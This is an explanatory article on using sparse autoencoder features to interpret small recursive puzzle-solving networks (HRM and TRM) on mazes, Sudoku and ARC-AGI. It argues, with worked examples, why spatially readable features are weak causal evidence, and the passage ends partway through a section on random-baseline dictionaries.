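# Sparse autoencoder features as hypotheses about spatial structure in neural reasoning models, and their limits as causal evidence

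## What are these reasoning models, and what is a sparse autoencoder feature?

Hierarchical and recursive reasoning models are small neural networks that solve grid puzzles by repeatedly updating a hidden state. A large language model working on a hard Sudoku usually writes out its steps as text, which people can read, though it may not accurately record how the model reached its answer. The puzzle-solving networks don't write out any steps, so anyone who wants to know how they reached a solution has to analyze the arrays of numbers they compute along the way.

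One tool for that job is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites an array of activations as a short list of active "features". Some features from these puzzle solvers seem to correspond to a single maze corridor or Sudoku box. The strength of such a match as evidence depends on quirks of the puzzles, the solvers and the autoencoder.

### The three puzzles and their segments

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used three tests that most later work has kept. In each, the network receives a grid and must output a grid, one symbol per cell.

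Maze-Hard consists of 30×30 mazes, 1,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. Every cell is a wall, open floor, the start or the goal, and the network has to mark a shortest route from start to goal. Wang and colleagues kept only mazes whose shortest route is longer than 110. Most of these mazes have several equally short routes, according to *Reasoning on the Simplex* (2026), but the stored answer contains only one. Exact-match accuracy can therefore count a correct route as wrong.

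Each Sudoku-Extreme puzzle has exactly one solution, so this problem doesn't arise. The grid is 9×9, and every row, column and 3×3 box must contain the digits 1 to 9 once each. Wang and colleagues measured difficulty by counting how often a fast solver program has to guess and backtrack. Their puzzles need 22 backtracks on average, compared with 0.45 for a recent handmade collection. The training set again has only 1,000 puzzles before shuffled copies are added, and the test set has about 423,000.

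Each ARC-AGI task shows two or three pairs of coloured grids, before and after an unstated transformation. The solver gets two attempts to apply the same transformation to a new grid of up to 30×30 cells. The transformation changes from task to task, which makes it hard to compare what a network does on one task with what it does on another. The benchmark has two editions, ARC-AGI-1 and the harder ARC-AGI-2.

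A researcher needs a unit larger than a cell to ask whether anything inside a network is "spatial". In *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, Miyanishi and Morimura (2026) use segments, which are groups of cells that the task links. In a maze, a segment is a corridor, a stretch of connected open cells. In Sudoku, it is a constraint group (a row, column or box), and most of their measurements use the box. In ARC-AGI, it is an object, a patch of same-coloured cells that touch along their edges.

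Some of these units are more natural than others. The rules of Sudoku define the boxes exactly, though each cell also belongs to two other constraint groups, its row and its column. The maze task doesn't define corridors, so the researcher has to choose where one ends and the next begins. An ARC-AGI object may be irrelevant if the hidden rule applies across patches of colour, a limitation that Miyanishi and Morimura raise themselves.

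### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has about 27 million parameters, far fewer than a typical language model. It flattens the grid into a sequence and turns the symbol in each cell into a vector of 512 numbers. It then maintains two hidden states, a high-level state z_H and a low-level state z_L, each with one vector of that size per cell. For a 900-cell maze, each state is a 900 by 512 table, or about 460,000 numbers. For a Sudoku, it is 81 by 512.

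Two separate modules update the two states. Both are four-layer Transformers, the architecture behind language models, and their attention layers let the vector at any cell draw on the vectors at all the others. Write x for the embedded puzzle, f_L for the low-level module and f_H for the high-level one. The updates are

```
z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H + x)
z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L)
```

One forward pass consists of two cycles, each with two low-level updates followed by one high-level update. An output head then converts the z_H vector at each cell into a digit, a path mark or a colour. The output head does not take z_L as input, so z_L can affect the answer only through z_H. The puzzle x is an input to every low-level update and reaches z_H only through z_L.

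The network produces an answer after one pass, but it is often a poor one. It then starts another pass from the states left by the previous one, for up to 16 passes in all. (Wang and colleagues call each pass a "segment", which is unrelated to the spatial sense of the word.) Over all 16 passes, the input goes through 384 layers, counting repeats, although the network stores only eight.

A small halting head also reads z_H after each pass and scores two options, stop or continue. Training rewards it for stopping only when the current answer is exactly right, so its scores come to track whether the puzzle is solved. Halting saves much training time because easy puzzles leave the batch early, but it matters less after training. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, notes that HRM runs all 16 passes at test time, and Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*,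 switch early stopping off to record a full trajectory, numbering the passes as steps 0 to 15.

During training, HRM receives a correction after every pass, but the error signal does not flow back into the previous pass. Within a pass, it reaches only the final update of each state. Wang and colleagues justify this shortcut, the one-step gradient approximation, by assuming that the states have roughly settled by then. Jolicoeur-Martineau doubts that they have. The usual alternative, backpropagation through time, sends the error back through all the updates and uses more memory. The shortcut is a possible explanation for what the features look like, as discussed later.

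### The Tiny Recursive Model

Jolicoeur-Martineau, at Samsung's AI lab in Montreal, asked how much of this machinery was necessary and threw most of it out. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has a single two-layer network f with 7 million parameters, or 5 million in the Sudoku version, which replaces attention with a simpler way of mixing information between cells. The same f updates both states:

```
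z_L ← f(z_L + z_H + x)     (n times)
z_H ← f(z_L + z_H)
```

Here n is six for Sudoku, and the cycle runs three times per pass. The maze and ARC-AGI versions that Miyanishi and Morimura analyse use four low-level updates instead of six. Since one network does both jobs, low-level and high-level calls differ only in whether the sum includes x. TRM keeps the 16 passes, the output head on z_H and a simplified halting head. It drops the one-step shortcut and sends the error back through the whole last cycle. This smaller network solved 87.4% of the Sudoku-Extreme test puzzles, compared with 55.0% for HRM.

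The purpose of the two states is open to interpretation. Wang and colleagues, inspired by the brain, describe the high-level module as doing slow, abstract planning and the low-level module as doing fast, detailed computation. Jolicoeur-Martineau gives a plainer account, in which z_H is the current answer in embedded form and z_L is the working that leads to the next one. She shows on a Sudoku example that z_H decodes to a solution and z_L does not. Miyanishi and Morimura treat the planning interpretation as a hypothesis to test, which seems right, because the name "high-level" is not evidence that a state is global.

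The split into two recurrent states doesn't seem to be the main source of the models' strength. Rodrigues and Kang trained a Transformer with one recurrent state and about as many parameters as HRM. At its best checkpoint, it solved 51.4% of 500 held-out Sudokus, slightly more than HRM did. A Transformer of the same size that makes a single pass never got above 0.4%, so repetition clearly matters on this task. The hierarchy may mostly be useful to researchers, because it gives them two separate states to manipulate.

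*Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) reports that a one-state variant of these models scores 92.1% on Sudoku-Extreme, and that both this variant and a retrained TRM score about 94% on Maze-Hard. It also reports scores of 50.0% and 8.3% on the two editions of ARC-AGI. A related iterative solver in *Diffusion as a Training Curriculum for Timestep-Free Iterative Reasoning* (2026) reaches 99.90% on Sudoku-Extreme. In *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026), three ordinary TRMs scored between 99.8% and 100% on mazes with a unique solution.

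The interpretability studies mostly examine older, weaker networks that have been publicly released. Rodrigues and Kang traced HRM's trajectories on 200 Sudokus, of which it solved 93. An explanation of how HRM solves Sudoku therefore has to fit a network that fails on about half of the hard puzzles.

### Superposition

Wang and colleagues decoded HRM's intermediate answers and tracked how they changed. On mazes, the network appeared to try several routes at once and then prune them. On Sudoku, the sequence looked like guessing and backtracking. They noted that this does not settle which algorithm the network runs. A decoded answer is only a projection of the state, and most of the 512 numbers at each cell could contribute to the computation in ways the output head does not show.

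The numbers in an activation vector are usually hard to interpret one at a time, because single units in neural networks often respond to several unrelated things. One possible explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents features as directions in activation space and uses more directions than the space has dimensions. A 512-dimensional space can hold at most 512 directions that are exactly perpendicular to one another, but vastly more that are nearly so. If only a few features are active at any moment, the overlap between them causes little interference.

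Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, put the hypothesis as a formula. An activation vector h is a weighted sum

```
h = a_1 f_1 + a_2 f_2 + … + a_m f_m
```

where the f_j are feature directions, m is much larger than the number of dimensions, and nearly all of the weights a_j are zero for any particular h. Nobody observes the f_j directly. The SAE is an attempt to learn them from a large sample of activations, and it inherits the hypothesis as an assumption.

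### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation h into a list of coefficients c, one for each feature in a learned dictionary. The decoder adds the features back up, each in proportion to its coefficient, and produces a rebuilt activation ĥ:

```
c = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)
ĥ = W_dec c + b_dec
```

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which is what allows a feature to be fully off. So a feature has two parts. Its column in W_dec is a direction in activation space, and its row in W_enc, together with a bias, is the rule for when the feature is active and how strongly. Training minimises

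```
loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖c‖₁
```

averaged over many activations. The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt vector. The second is the L1 norm of the coefficients, the sum of their absolute values, multiplied by a constant λ. Raising λ makes the list of active features shorter and the copy worse. Nothing in the loss refers to corridors, boxes or any other human concept, and nothing in it refers to the puzzle solver's answer either. A feature earns its place by helping to rebuild activations cheaply.

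Researchers choose the dictionary size. Miyanishi and Morimura use 2,048 features for the 512-dimensional vectors, with λ = 0.001 and a separate SAE for each of the two states. Rodrigues and Kang tried several sizes and also settled on 2,048, with λ = 0.01. These SAEs have four times as many features as dimensions, which is modest compared with SAEs for language models, which often have 16 to 64 times as many. Because the input is the vector of one cell, each feature has its own coefficient at every cell of the grid, and a person can shade the maze by that coefficient and look for a shape.

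Many of the 2,048 features are dead, meaning they never become active on the data, or nearly so. Rodrigues and Kang counted 704 dead features in one dictionary, and another 1,095 that were active less than 0.1% of the time. The remaining 249 account for nearly all the activity, and 38 of those were active more than half the time, which is too often to call them sparse. A random sample of features from such a dictionary will therefore contain mostly features that are rarely or never active.

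The copy is never perfect, and the difference between h and ĥ is the reconstruction error. Researchers often summarise it as explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a copy no better than always guessing the average activation. A high score is limited evidence that an SAE has learned the true features, because Korznikov and colleagues found that an SAE can reconstruct activations well while missing most of them.

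### A worked example

In a small example, each activation has two numbers and the dictionary has four features, more than the number of dimensions. Feature 1 points right, (1, 0), feature 2 up, (0, 1), feature 3 left, (−1, 0), and feature 4 down, (0, −1). The encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction, subtracts 0.2 and sets anything negative to zero. The decoder has no bias.

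For h = (3, −1), the four products are 3, −1, −3 and 1. After the subtraction and the ReLU, the coefficients are c = (2.8, 0, 0, 0.8), so two of the four features are active. Decoding gives 2.8 × (1, 0) + 0.8 × (0, −1) = (2.8, −0.8). The reconstruction error is (0.2, −0.2), with a squared length of 0.08. If λ is 0.01, the sparsity penalty adds 0.01 × 3.6 = 0.036, and the loss for this vector is 0.116.

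Setting feature 4's coefficient to zero and decoding again gives (2.8, 0). Compared with the original (3, −1), the second number has changed by 1.0, with 0.8 from removing the feature and 0.2 from reconstruction error. The first number has also changed by 0.2, even though feature 1's coefficient stayed the same.

That stray movement is small here, but in a real network it carries into every later update, along with the effect of the missing feature. One remedy is to add the original error back after decoding, which gives (3, −0.2) and changes only what feature 4 contributed. Rodrigues and Kang say they encode, zero, decode and let the run continue, and they do not mention this correction. Their comparisons with an untouched run may therefore include some damage caused by the SAE rather than by removing the features.

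In the example, features 1 and 3 point in opposite directions, so if both were active at once, they would cancel and the encoder could not recover either. Superposition therefore works only if such features are rarely active together.

### Probes, ablations and patches

Three other techniques are common in this literature. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to predict some task variable from the activations, such as whether the digit in a cell already appears elsewhere in its row. High accuracy shows that the information is present and easy to extract, but does not show whether the network uses it.

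In an ablation, the researcher removes something during a run and measures how the output changes. The researcher can remove an SAE feature, as above, set a whole state to zero, or remove a single direction w of length one by replacing z with z − (z·w)w.

In activation patching, a researcher replaces or perturbs an activation during a run and tracks the effects. In finite-noise patching, the researcher adds random noise of a fixed size to one cell's vector and tracks where the change spreads. Donor patching instead uses a state from a different puzzle as the replacement.

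A probe only reads a model's activations, whereas ablation and patching change them. Researchers can use an SAE in either way, by looking at where a feature is active or by removing it and looking at what happens. Miyanishi and Morimura removed features and found that, for some of those with the largest effects, most of the damage was within a pair of corridors or a pair of boxes.

A feature that lines up with a corridor or a box may simply reflect the layout of the puzzle. The match alone doesn't show that the feature is a piece of the algorithm, such as a unit that handles that corridor while other units handle the rest of the maze. The layout is part of the input, and the puzzle x enters every low-level update. Rodrigues and Kang could read walls and open cells from both states with 100% accuracy at the first step, before most of the computation. We should expect some spatial pattern in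 the activations of any network that takes in a grid cell by cell, however it finds the route.

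## How is a feature matched to a corridor or a Sudoku box?

A sparse autoencoder's features come without labels. To call one of them a corridor feature, a researcher has to compare a map of the corridors with either the feature's activity or the effect of removing the feature. These two comparisons can give different results.

Researchers who study language models mostly interpret a feature by collecting the passages that activate it most strongly and having another language model summarise what the passages share. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, object that such a summary leaves out how the model's computation would change without the feature. A feature's effect can also differ from what activates it. In the language model Llama-3.1-8B, many early-layer features respond to a recognisable group of input words, but almost none push the model towards a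 recognisable group of output words. In the last layer, more than half of the features do.

To check whether the second group affects the output, Liu and Deng removed features one at a time and measured the change in the logit of the word each feature should promote. Logits are the raw scores that a network turns into probabilities. They paired each feature with a control of matched size from the same layer that was active at the same place but had no recognisable output words. Across 16 sets of comparisons, the feature with recognisable words had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs. Its median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 logits, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls.

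In a puzzle solver too, the cells where a feature is active could differ from the cells where it has an effect. A feature might be active all along a corridor but have an effect only at the junction where the corridor ends. Or it might be active at one cell and affect a whole corridor, because the attention layers carry its effect to other cells.

Miyanishi and Morimura match features by effect. Their method removes features from the start, so "this corridor" describes where the answer changes when the feature is missing, and not only where the feature is active. That makes their labels stronger evidence than labels based on activity alone. (Rodrigues and Kang also compared features with symbolic task variables and found none devoted to a single one.)

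### From hidden states to a ranked list

HRM updates its states 96 times over a full run. Miyanishi and Morimura first chose one cycle and trained their autoencoders on its states. They looked for a window when the hidden states change quickly and the output head starts to decode something like an answer, and they found one early in the run. The halting head's scores point to the same window.

The case for a single decisive moment is strongest on mazes, where most of the change comes early. On Sudoku, the network refines its answer over more steps, and on ARC-AGI there is no sharp drop. An autoencoder trained on an early Sudoku cycle could therefore miss features that matter only when the network corrects mistakes later.

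At the chosen cycle, they train one autoencoder on the z_H vectors and another on the z_L vectors, each with 2,048 features and a λ of 0.001. The autoencoders are trained separately, so feature 300 for z_H has no connection to feature 300 for z_L.

Then they remove features one at a time and measure how much the network's output changes. In their Sudoku analysis, they record the change in the logits at every cell that isn't a clue. They sum these changes over the cells to get each feature's total impact, then rank the features by it.

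Rodrigues and Kang rank features by how strongly they activate. A strongly active feature may make no difference to the answer, so ranking by impact seems better for finding mechanisms, but total impact favours features with broad effects. A feature that shifts the logits by 0.01 at each of a maze's 900 cells has a total impact of 9. One that shifts them by 0.5 at each of the 12 cells in a corridor has a total impact of 6, even though it looks far more specialised. Small local features could easily rank too low for anyone to examine them.

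### From a ranked list to a label

For each high-ranking feature, Miyanishi and Morimura compute how much of the effect falls within a segment. Write Δ_i for the size of the change at cell i. The share for a segment S is then

```
share(S) = (sum of Δ_i over the cells in S) / (sum of Δ_i over all cells)
```

If removing a feature changes the logits on a Sudoku grid by 50 in total, and 30 of this falls in the top-left and top-middle boxes, that pair's share is 0.6. An effect spread evenly over the grid would give the pair 2/9, or about 0.22. Someone looking at the map would probably call this a feature for those two boxes.

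The share doesn't show which digit gained or lost, so a feature that suppresses a wrong 7 in one box can get the same share as one whose removal scrambles the whole box. The share also depends on how many cells are counted. If a puzzle has 57 empty cells and two of its boxes have eight each, an even spread over the empty cells gives that pair 28%, compared with 22% over all 81 cells.

Matching a feature by its effect may also be less independent of matching by activity than it seems. Zeroing a feature removes it from every cell where it is active, and the output head converts z_H to an answer one cell at a time. Removing a z_H feature that is active along a corridor will therefore tend to change the output along that corridor, even if no information moves between cells afterwards. The map of effects would then mostly repeat the map of activity. The overlap shouldn't be complete, because later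 updates can spread the change to other cells, and a feature in z_L can reach the answer only through such updates.

### The two clearest matches

Miyanishi and Morimura present two HRM features as their clearest examples. The effect of one is concentrated in two corridors of a maze, and the effect of the other in two boxes of a Sudoku.

The maze feature suggests a mechanism for choosing a route. In Wang and colleagues' decoded answers, HRM seemed to try several routes at once and then prune them. A feature that represented the comparison between two candidate corridors would be consistent with this. Removing it should make the network's predictions less certain in those corridors, with little effect on certainty in the rest of the maze.

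The Sudoku feature suggests a constraint that passes between boxes. Two boxes side by side share three rows, so if the 7 in the left box has to be in its top row, the 7 in the right box can't be in that row. Human solvers often make this inference, and a feature that carried it would mainly affect those two boxes. Removing the feature should raise the logit for 7 in the top row of the right box and do little to the other digits. This prediction is more specific than "the effect falls in two boxes", and the share of the effect in those boxes can't confirm it because it adds the digits together.

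The two labels also differ in what they could mean on a new puzzle. The top-left box is in the same place in every Sudoku, so a researcher can look for the same effect in thousands of other grids. A corridor exists in only one maze, but the autoencoder has one dictionary for all mazes, so a feature can't stand for "this corridor" in general. It might stand for a fixed region of the grid that this corridor crosses, or for a role, such as "a dead end near the goal". These possibilities imply quite different mechanisms, and a researcher can't tell them apart using only one maze.

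The damage could also cover two corridors for a reason unrelated to what the feature represents. Most Maze-Hard mazes have several equally short routes. If a disturbance switches the network's answer from one of these routes to another, the answer changes along both the corridor the old route used and the corridor the new route uses. Removing a random direction of the same size might cause the same switch.

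Sudoku has a weaker version of this problem. Each digit appears once per row, so a disturbance that moves a digit to the wrong box tends to leave a gap in another box in the same row. The rules therefore lead us to expect errors in pairs of boxes. Neither explanation shows that the two features are accidents, but under either one, the same kind of picture would appear even if no unit handled corridors or boxes.

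### How typical the examples are

Miyanishi and Morimura also show the other high-impact features they examined, and say that the two HRM examples are the strongest. Many of the others are "balanced or less cleanly aligned with the chosen segments". The clean examples come from HRM, although the noise-patching experiments found the strongest spatial concentration in TRM. If clean SAE features were a direct sign of local computation, we would expect TRM to have the cleaner features.

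They also ran a broader test on Sudoku that doesn't rely on selected pictures. They took the 30 features with the largest total impact from each state, removed them one at a time, and sorted the effects by the Sudoku rule that links one cell to another. A pair of cells counts as "box" if both are in the same box, "row" or "column" if they share one of those but not a box, and "other" if no rule connects them.

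The chance level follows from counting. Any cell has 80 others to pair with. Eight are in its box, six more are in its row, six more are in its column and 60 are unrelated to it. An effect that ignored the rules would therefore fall into the four categories in these proportions:

| Link between the two cells | Other cells | Chance share |
|---|---|---|
| Same box | 8 | 0.10 |
| Same row, different box | 6 | 0.075 |
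| Same column, different box | 6 | 0.075 |
| No shared rule | 60 | 0.75 |

The effects of the top features stayed near these values in both HRM and TRM. Miyanishi and Morimura conclude that sensitivity to particular Sudoku constraints is a collective property of the representation, and that individual sparse features don't carry it. (Their Jacobian analysis, which uses linear approximations of the network, does show a preference for some constraint types.)

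This is evidence against the most influential features typically being Sudoku-rule units, but it is compatible with the showcase feature.

Averaging across features can hide the few that match a box. Suppose that two of the 30 features have 60% of their effect in the same box and the other 28 are at the chance level of 10%. The average box share would be 13%, which is hard to tell apart from 10% on a chart. A histogram of the 30 individual values would be more informative.

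The test also measures something different from the share. If a feature were active in the top-left box and had all its effect in the centre box, its share for the centre box would be 1, but the test would class the effect as "other" because the two boxes have no row or column in common. Sorting cells into linked pairs also requires a source cell, and a feature can be active at many cells at once. The description of the test specifies the target cells but doesn't explain how to choose a feature's source cell.

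Finally, the 30 top-ranked features are only about 1.5% of each dictionary, and the ranking favours features with broad effects. Some of the other features might have small effects specific to a single box. Together they might matter a lot, though the test provides no evidence that they do.

### Agreement with a different measure of locality

If spatially local features reflect how the network actually computes, a different measure of locality should identify the same parts of the grid. Miyanishi and Morimura checked this with the Jacobian, which describes how a tiny change to the state at one cell alters the state at another. For each cell position, they compared the locality of the SAE effects with that of the Jacobian. A correlation of 1 would mean the two measures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 would mean they have no linear relation.

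| Task | HRM | TRM |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.01 | near 0 |
| Sudoku | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| ARC-AGI | 0.15 | 0.51 |

The two measures of locality agree moderately for HRM on Sudoku and for TRM on ARC-AGI, and weakly or not at all elsewhere. The TRM maze correlation is based on only 114 positions, so it is weak evidence either way. The HRM maze correlation, based on nearly 11,000 positions, is effectively zero, and the corridor example comes from this setting. The box example comes from HRM on Sudoku, where the correlation is 0.48, so one measure accounts for only about 23% of the variation in the other.

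The two measures needn't agree perfectly, because the Jacobian describes the effect of very small changes, whereas removing a feature can be a large change. Miyanishi and Morimura treat them as complementary. But their agreement follows no pattern across tasks and models, so it is hard to use one as support for the other. Neither HRM nor TRM consistently shows closer agreement, and the two ARC-AGI figures aren't quite comparable, since HRM was working on ARC-AGI-2 and TRM on ARC-AGI-1.

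The HRM Sudoku figure is also probably less precise than it looks. Its confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.50 is based on 8,100 positions, 81 cells in each of 100 puzzles. Cells in the same puzzle aren't independent, because they share clues and constraints. In *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019) call this problem inflating the units of analysis, which means counting every observation as a separate case when there are fewer real cases. They also warn that a correlation can arise because the data contain two distinct groups. Clue cells and empty cells might well be two such groups here. If both measures were higher at clue cells, they would correlate even if they were unrelated within each group.

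### Choosing the segment after seeing the effect

Another problem with the share is that researchers usually remove the feature before they name any boxes. They look at where the effect is largest and describe the feature by the segments they find there. The share for those segments will be high partly because the researchers picked them for having a high share.

To gauge the size of this effect, suppose that removing a feature changes each of the 81 cells by an independent random amount with an exponential distribution, which produces many small changes and a few large ones. Every box is equally likely to be affected, so two boxes that the researcher named in advance will hold 18/81 of the total change on average, or 22%.

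Picking the best pair of boxes after seeing the results inflates the pair's share of the total change, even for a feature that has nothing to do with boxes. If the average change at a cell is 1, the average total for a box is 9, with a standard deviation of 3, so some boxes will be well above 9 by luck. The two largest of the nine totals add up to about 25.7 on average, out of an average of 81 for the whole grid. The best pair therefore holds about 32% of the change, compared with an average of 22% for a pair chosen in advance.

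Searching across features as well makes this worse. If the researcher has 30 such features and displays the one with the neatest map, its best pair will typically hold a little under 40% of the effect, almost twice the 22% that seemed like the natural comparison.

These figures are illustrative and don't estimate the error in Miyanishi and Morimura's examples. Real effects are unlikely to be independent from cell to cell, and they may be much more concentrated. If removing a feature changes only four cells, the best two boxes hold at least half the effect wherever those cells are. A share of 0.6 would therefore be far less remarkable for an effect covering four cells than for one covering the whole grid.

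Mazes leave even more room for this. The nine boxes in a Sudoku grid make 36 possible pairs, while 20 corridors in a maze make 190. Corridors also differ in length, and a long one collects more of the effect because it has more cells. And because the researcher decides where one corridor ends and the next begins, a different rule could turn a messy match into a clean one or the reverse.

Neuroscientists call this problem circular analysis, or double dipping. Makin and Orban de Xivry give the example of a team that finds no overall change in the firing of a group of neurons after a manipulation. The team then notices that some neurons fired more and others less, splits them by their activity before the manipulation, and gets a significant result. That result is unreliable because the team used the same data to choose the split and to test it. A neuron that happened to fire little at first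 will probably fire more at the next measurement, even without a manipulation.

A search can also find spurious matches in a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes running 300 sentences from film reviews through a language model with random weights and searching its activations for correlations with whether the review was positive. The search found "significant" correlations, which disappear after a standard correction for the number of comparisons. A harder problem, according to the paper, is an effect that is large compared with chance but no larger than the same analysis would find in a randomised network. Checking a corridor feature for this problem would mean training an autoencoder on an HRM with random weights, running the same search and seeing how neat its best pair of corridors looks.

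A match could be strong enough to hold up despite these problems. To test this, the researcher needs to compare the best pair for the real feature, not with 22%, but with the best pair the same search finds for something that shouldn't have a match. The researcher could also choose the pair on some puzzles and measure its share on others. This second check works well for boxes, which are in the same place in every puzzle, but for corridors it first requires a rule that identifies the corresponding corridor in a new maze.

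### What a match is useful for

Miyanishi and Morimura describe the features as "readable segment-level hypotheses" and base their main claims on noise patching. The matches are quite useful as hypotheses because they narrow down where to intervene. The two dictionaries contain 4,096 features in total, an HRM run has at least 96 updates at which to intervene, and most combinations will do nothing interesting. A match gives researchers a specific feature to test, in one of the two states and at a particular cycle, and a prediction of where the answer should change.

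The Sudoku example could be restated as a prediction that, on puzzles not used to select the feature, removing it from z_H at a specified cycle will change the logits in the two boxes more than removing comparable features will. This prediction is more valuable than a label because it could turn out to be false. If the feature is thought to carry a constraint between the boxes, the researcher can also specify the digit and the cells. For a maze feature, the researcher has to decide beforehand whether they expect the effect to stay at the same grid position or move with a corridor that plays the same role.

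The choice of such hypotheses depends partly on whether researchers already know the concept they're interested in. If they do, *Position* (2025) says, they have many other natural methods for working with it. The paper argues for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, because they can list concepts that nobody had thought to look for, which researchers can then study further.

Corridors and boxes are about the most obvious concepts to look for in these puzzles, and matching features to them is the job at which an SAE has the least advantage. If HRM represents a maze in terms of something else, such as distance to the goal or places where two candidate routes meet, the evidence may be among the high-impact features that don't match any corridor. A researcher looking for the network's own units might do better to start with those features, even though they make worse illustrations.

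## Why is a readable feature weak evidence of a mechanism?

The label "corridor feature" can stand for any of four claims, which need very different amounts of evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Why it could hold without a corridor mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| The feature correlates with the corridor | A comparison of its activity with a corridor map, on mazes that played no part in choosing the label | The layout is part of the input, so many directions will correlate with it |
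| Removing the feature changes something | An ablation, compared with a run that has the same reconstruction error | Removing almost any direction might change the output |
| Removing the feature changes the corridor more than controls do | The same ablation on matched random controls, with the corridor chosen in advance | The feature may overlap with something else that the model uses there |
| The model uses the feature as the hypothesis says | An intervention on the hypothesised variable alone, with a correct prediction of how the answer changes | A rival hypothesis might make the same prediction |

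In Miyanishi and Morimura's two best examples, removing the feature has an effect. Their plots compare the damage in the chosen corridors or boxes with the damage elsewhere in the same puzzle, but this comparison doesn't show that removing these features does more damage there than removing comparable features would. Liu and Deng used paired removals to test for such a difference in a language model. Miyanishi and Morimura write that SAE ablations "do not by themselves establish causal reach".

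### A cell with two variables

Suppose the state at each maze cell holds only two numbers, c and p. The first is copied from the input and is 1 if the cell belongs to a certain corridor and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the network has put the cell on the solution path and 0 otherwise. The output head's logit for "path" at a cell equals p and does not depend on c. If each variable is 1 in half of the cells and their correlation is 0.9, they agree in 95% of cells.

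A feature along (1, 0) is active exactly where c is 1. It predicts the solution path correctly in 95% of cells, and a person looking at its activity map could reasonably call it a path-planning feature. But ablating it turns (c, p) into (0, p). The output head still reads p, so the answer stays the same in every cell. (Something like this may be common in HRM, where Rodrigues and Kang could decode many task variables whose directions were no more damaging to remove than random ones.)

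A feature along (0.8, 0.6), which also has length one, has the coefficient 0.8c + 0.6p. This coefficient has a correlation of 0.98 with c and 0.97 with p. Ablating the feature changes the logit from p to 0.64p − 0.48c.

| Cell | c | p | Logit before | Logit after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the corridor, on the path | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.16 | −0.84 |
| In the corridor, off the path | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.48 | −0.48 |
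| Outside the corridor, on the path | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.64 | −0.36 |
| Outside both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These changes happen only because the feature's direction has a component of 0.6 along p. But they follow the corridor more closely than the path, because corridor cells off the path change more than path cells outside the corridor. A researcher would find most of the effect inside the corridor, and the feature could easily beat matched random controls. It would still be wrong to conclude that the network uses corridor membership to choose its answer, because the output doesn't depend on c.

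To find this out, the researcher could change c in the state while leaving p alone, and see that the answer doesn't change. They could also look at the cells where c and p disagree, where the network's answer follows p. This is much harder in a real network, because the researcher doesn't know that p exists or which direction it has. Also, at a correlation of 0.9, only about 45 cells in a 900-cell maze would separate the two explanations.

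Training can also favour a feature that mixes c and p. In a cell where both are 1, reconstructing the vector with separate features takes coefficients that add up to 2. A single feature halfway between them, along (0.71, 0.71), reconstructs the same vector with a coefficient of 1.41. The mixed feature therefore has a lower L1 penalty in these cells, which make up nearly half of the total.

### When a used feature shows no effect

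Ablation can mislead in the opposite direction too. Suppose the state holds two copies of p, and the output head marks a cell as path if either copy is 1. Removing either copy alone changes nothing, but removing both erases the path. Each single ablation gives the same null result as ablating c did, even though the network's whole answer depends on p.

Removing one of two copies of a signal can leave accuracy unchanged even when the other copy only partly compensates. If the output head averages the two copies and marks a cell whenever the result is above 0.4, removing one copy lowers the logit from 1 to 0.5, and every marked cell stays marked. The change would be visible in the logits but not in the number of mazes solved.

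Removing features in pairs would expose a single backup copy, but a dictionary of 2,048 features has about 2.1 million pairs, and the network could store more than two copies. Rodrigues and Kang interpret their ablation results as a sign that HRM spreads its computation across the activation space. That would be consistent with redundancy but isn't the same thing. Removing one of ten directions does some damage if the network spreads a quantity over them and needs all ten, but may do none if each direction holds its own copy.

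A null result from removing a single feature is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use it. In HRM, later updates also receive the puzzle again, so they might rebuild what the researcher removed.

### Synthetic data with known features

An SAE may also fail to find the network's features, and nobody can check this directly on a real network. Korznikov and colleagues therefore made synthetic activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation by adding up about 20 of them in varying amounts. Then they trained four types of SAE on these activations, each with 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time. These were the correct dictionary size and sparsity, which a researcher doesn't know for a real network.

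In the more realistic version of the test, some features were active thousands of times more often than others. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7–9% of the true features. TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest coefficients for each activation, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequently active.

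When every feature was equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types recovered almost none, at an explained variance of about 67%. BatchTopK found only three of the 3,200, counting a feature as found if some learned direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

The exact percentages probably don't carry over to puzzle solvers. The test didn't include the ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty that Miyanishi and Morimura use. It also had 32 features per dimension, whereas their dictionaries have four, and Korznikov and colleagues say that smaller ratios make recovery easier. Korznikov and colleagues also assumed that features activate independently, which is unlikely in a maze. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK again did best and the others did poorly. More generally,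 explained variance couldn't distinguish a dictionary with 43% of the true features from one with 7%. The bias towards frequent features also matters, because a feature for an unusual maze situation would be rare.

### Dictionaries with frozen random parts

Korznikov and colleagues then compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines on two real language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. In each baseline, random numbers replace part of what an SAE normally learns.

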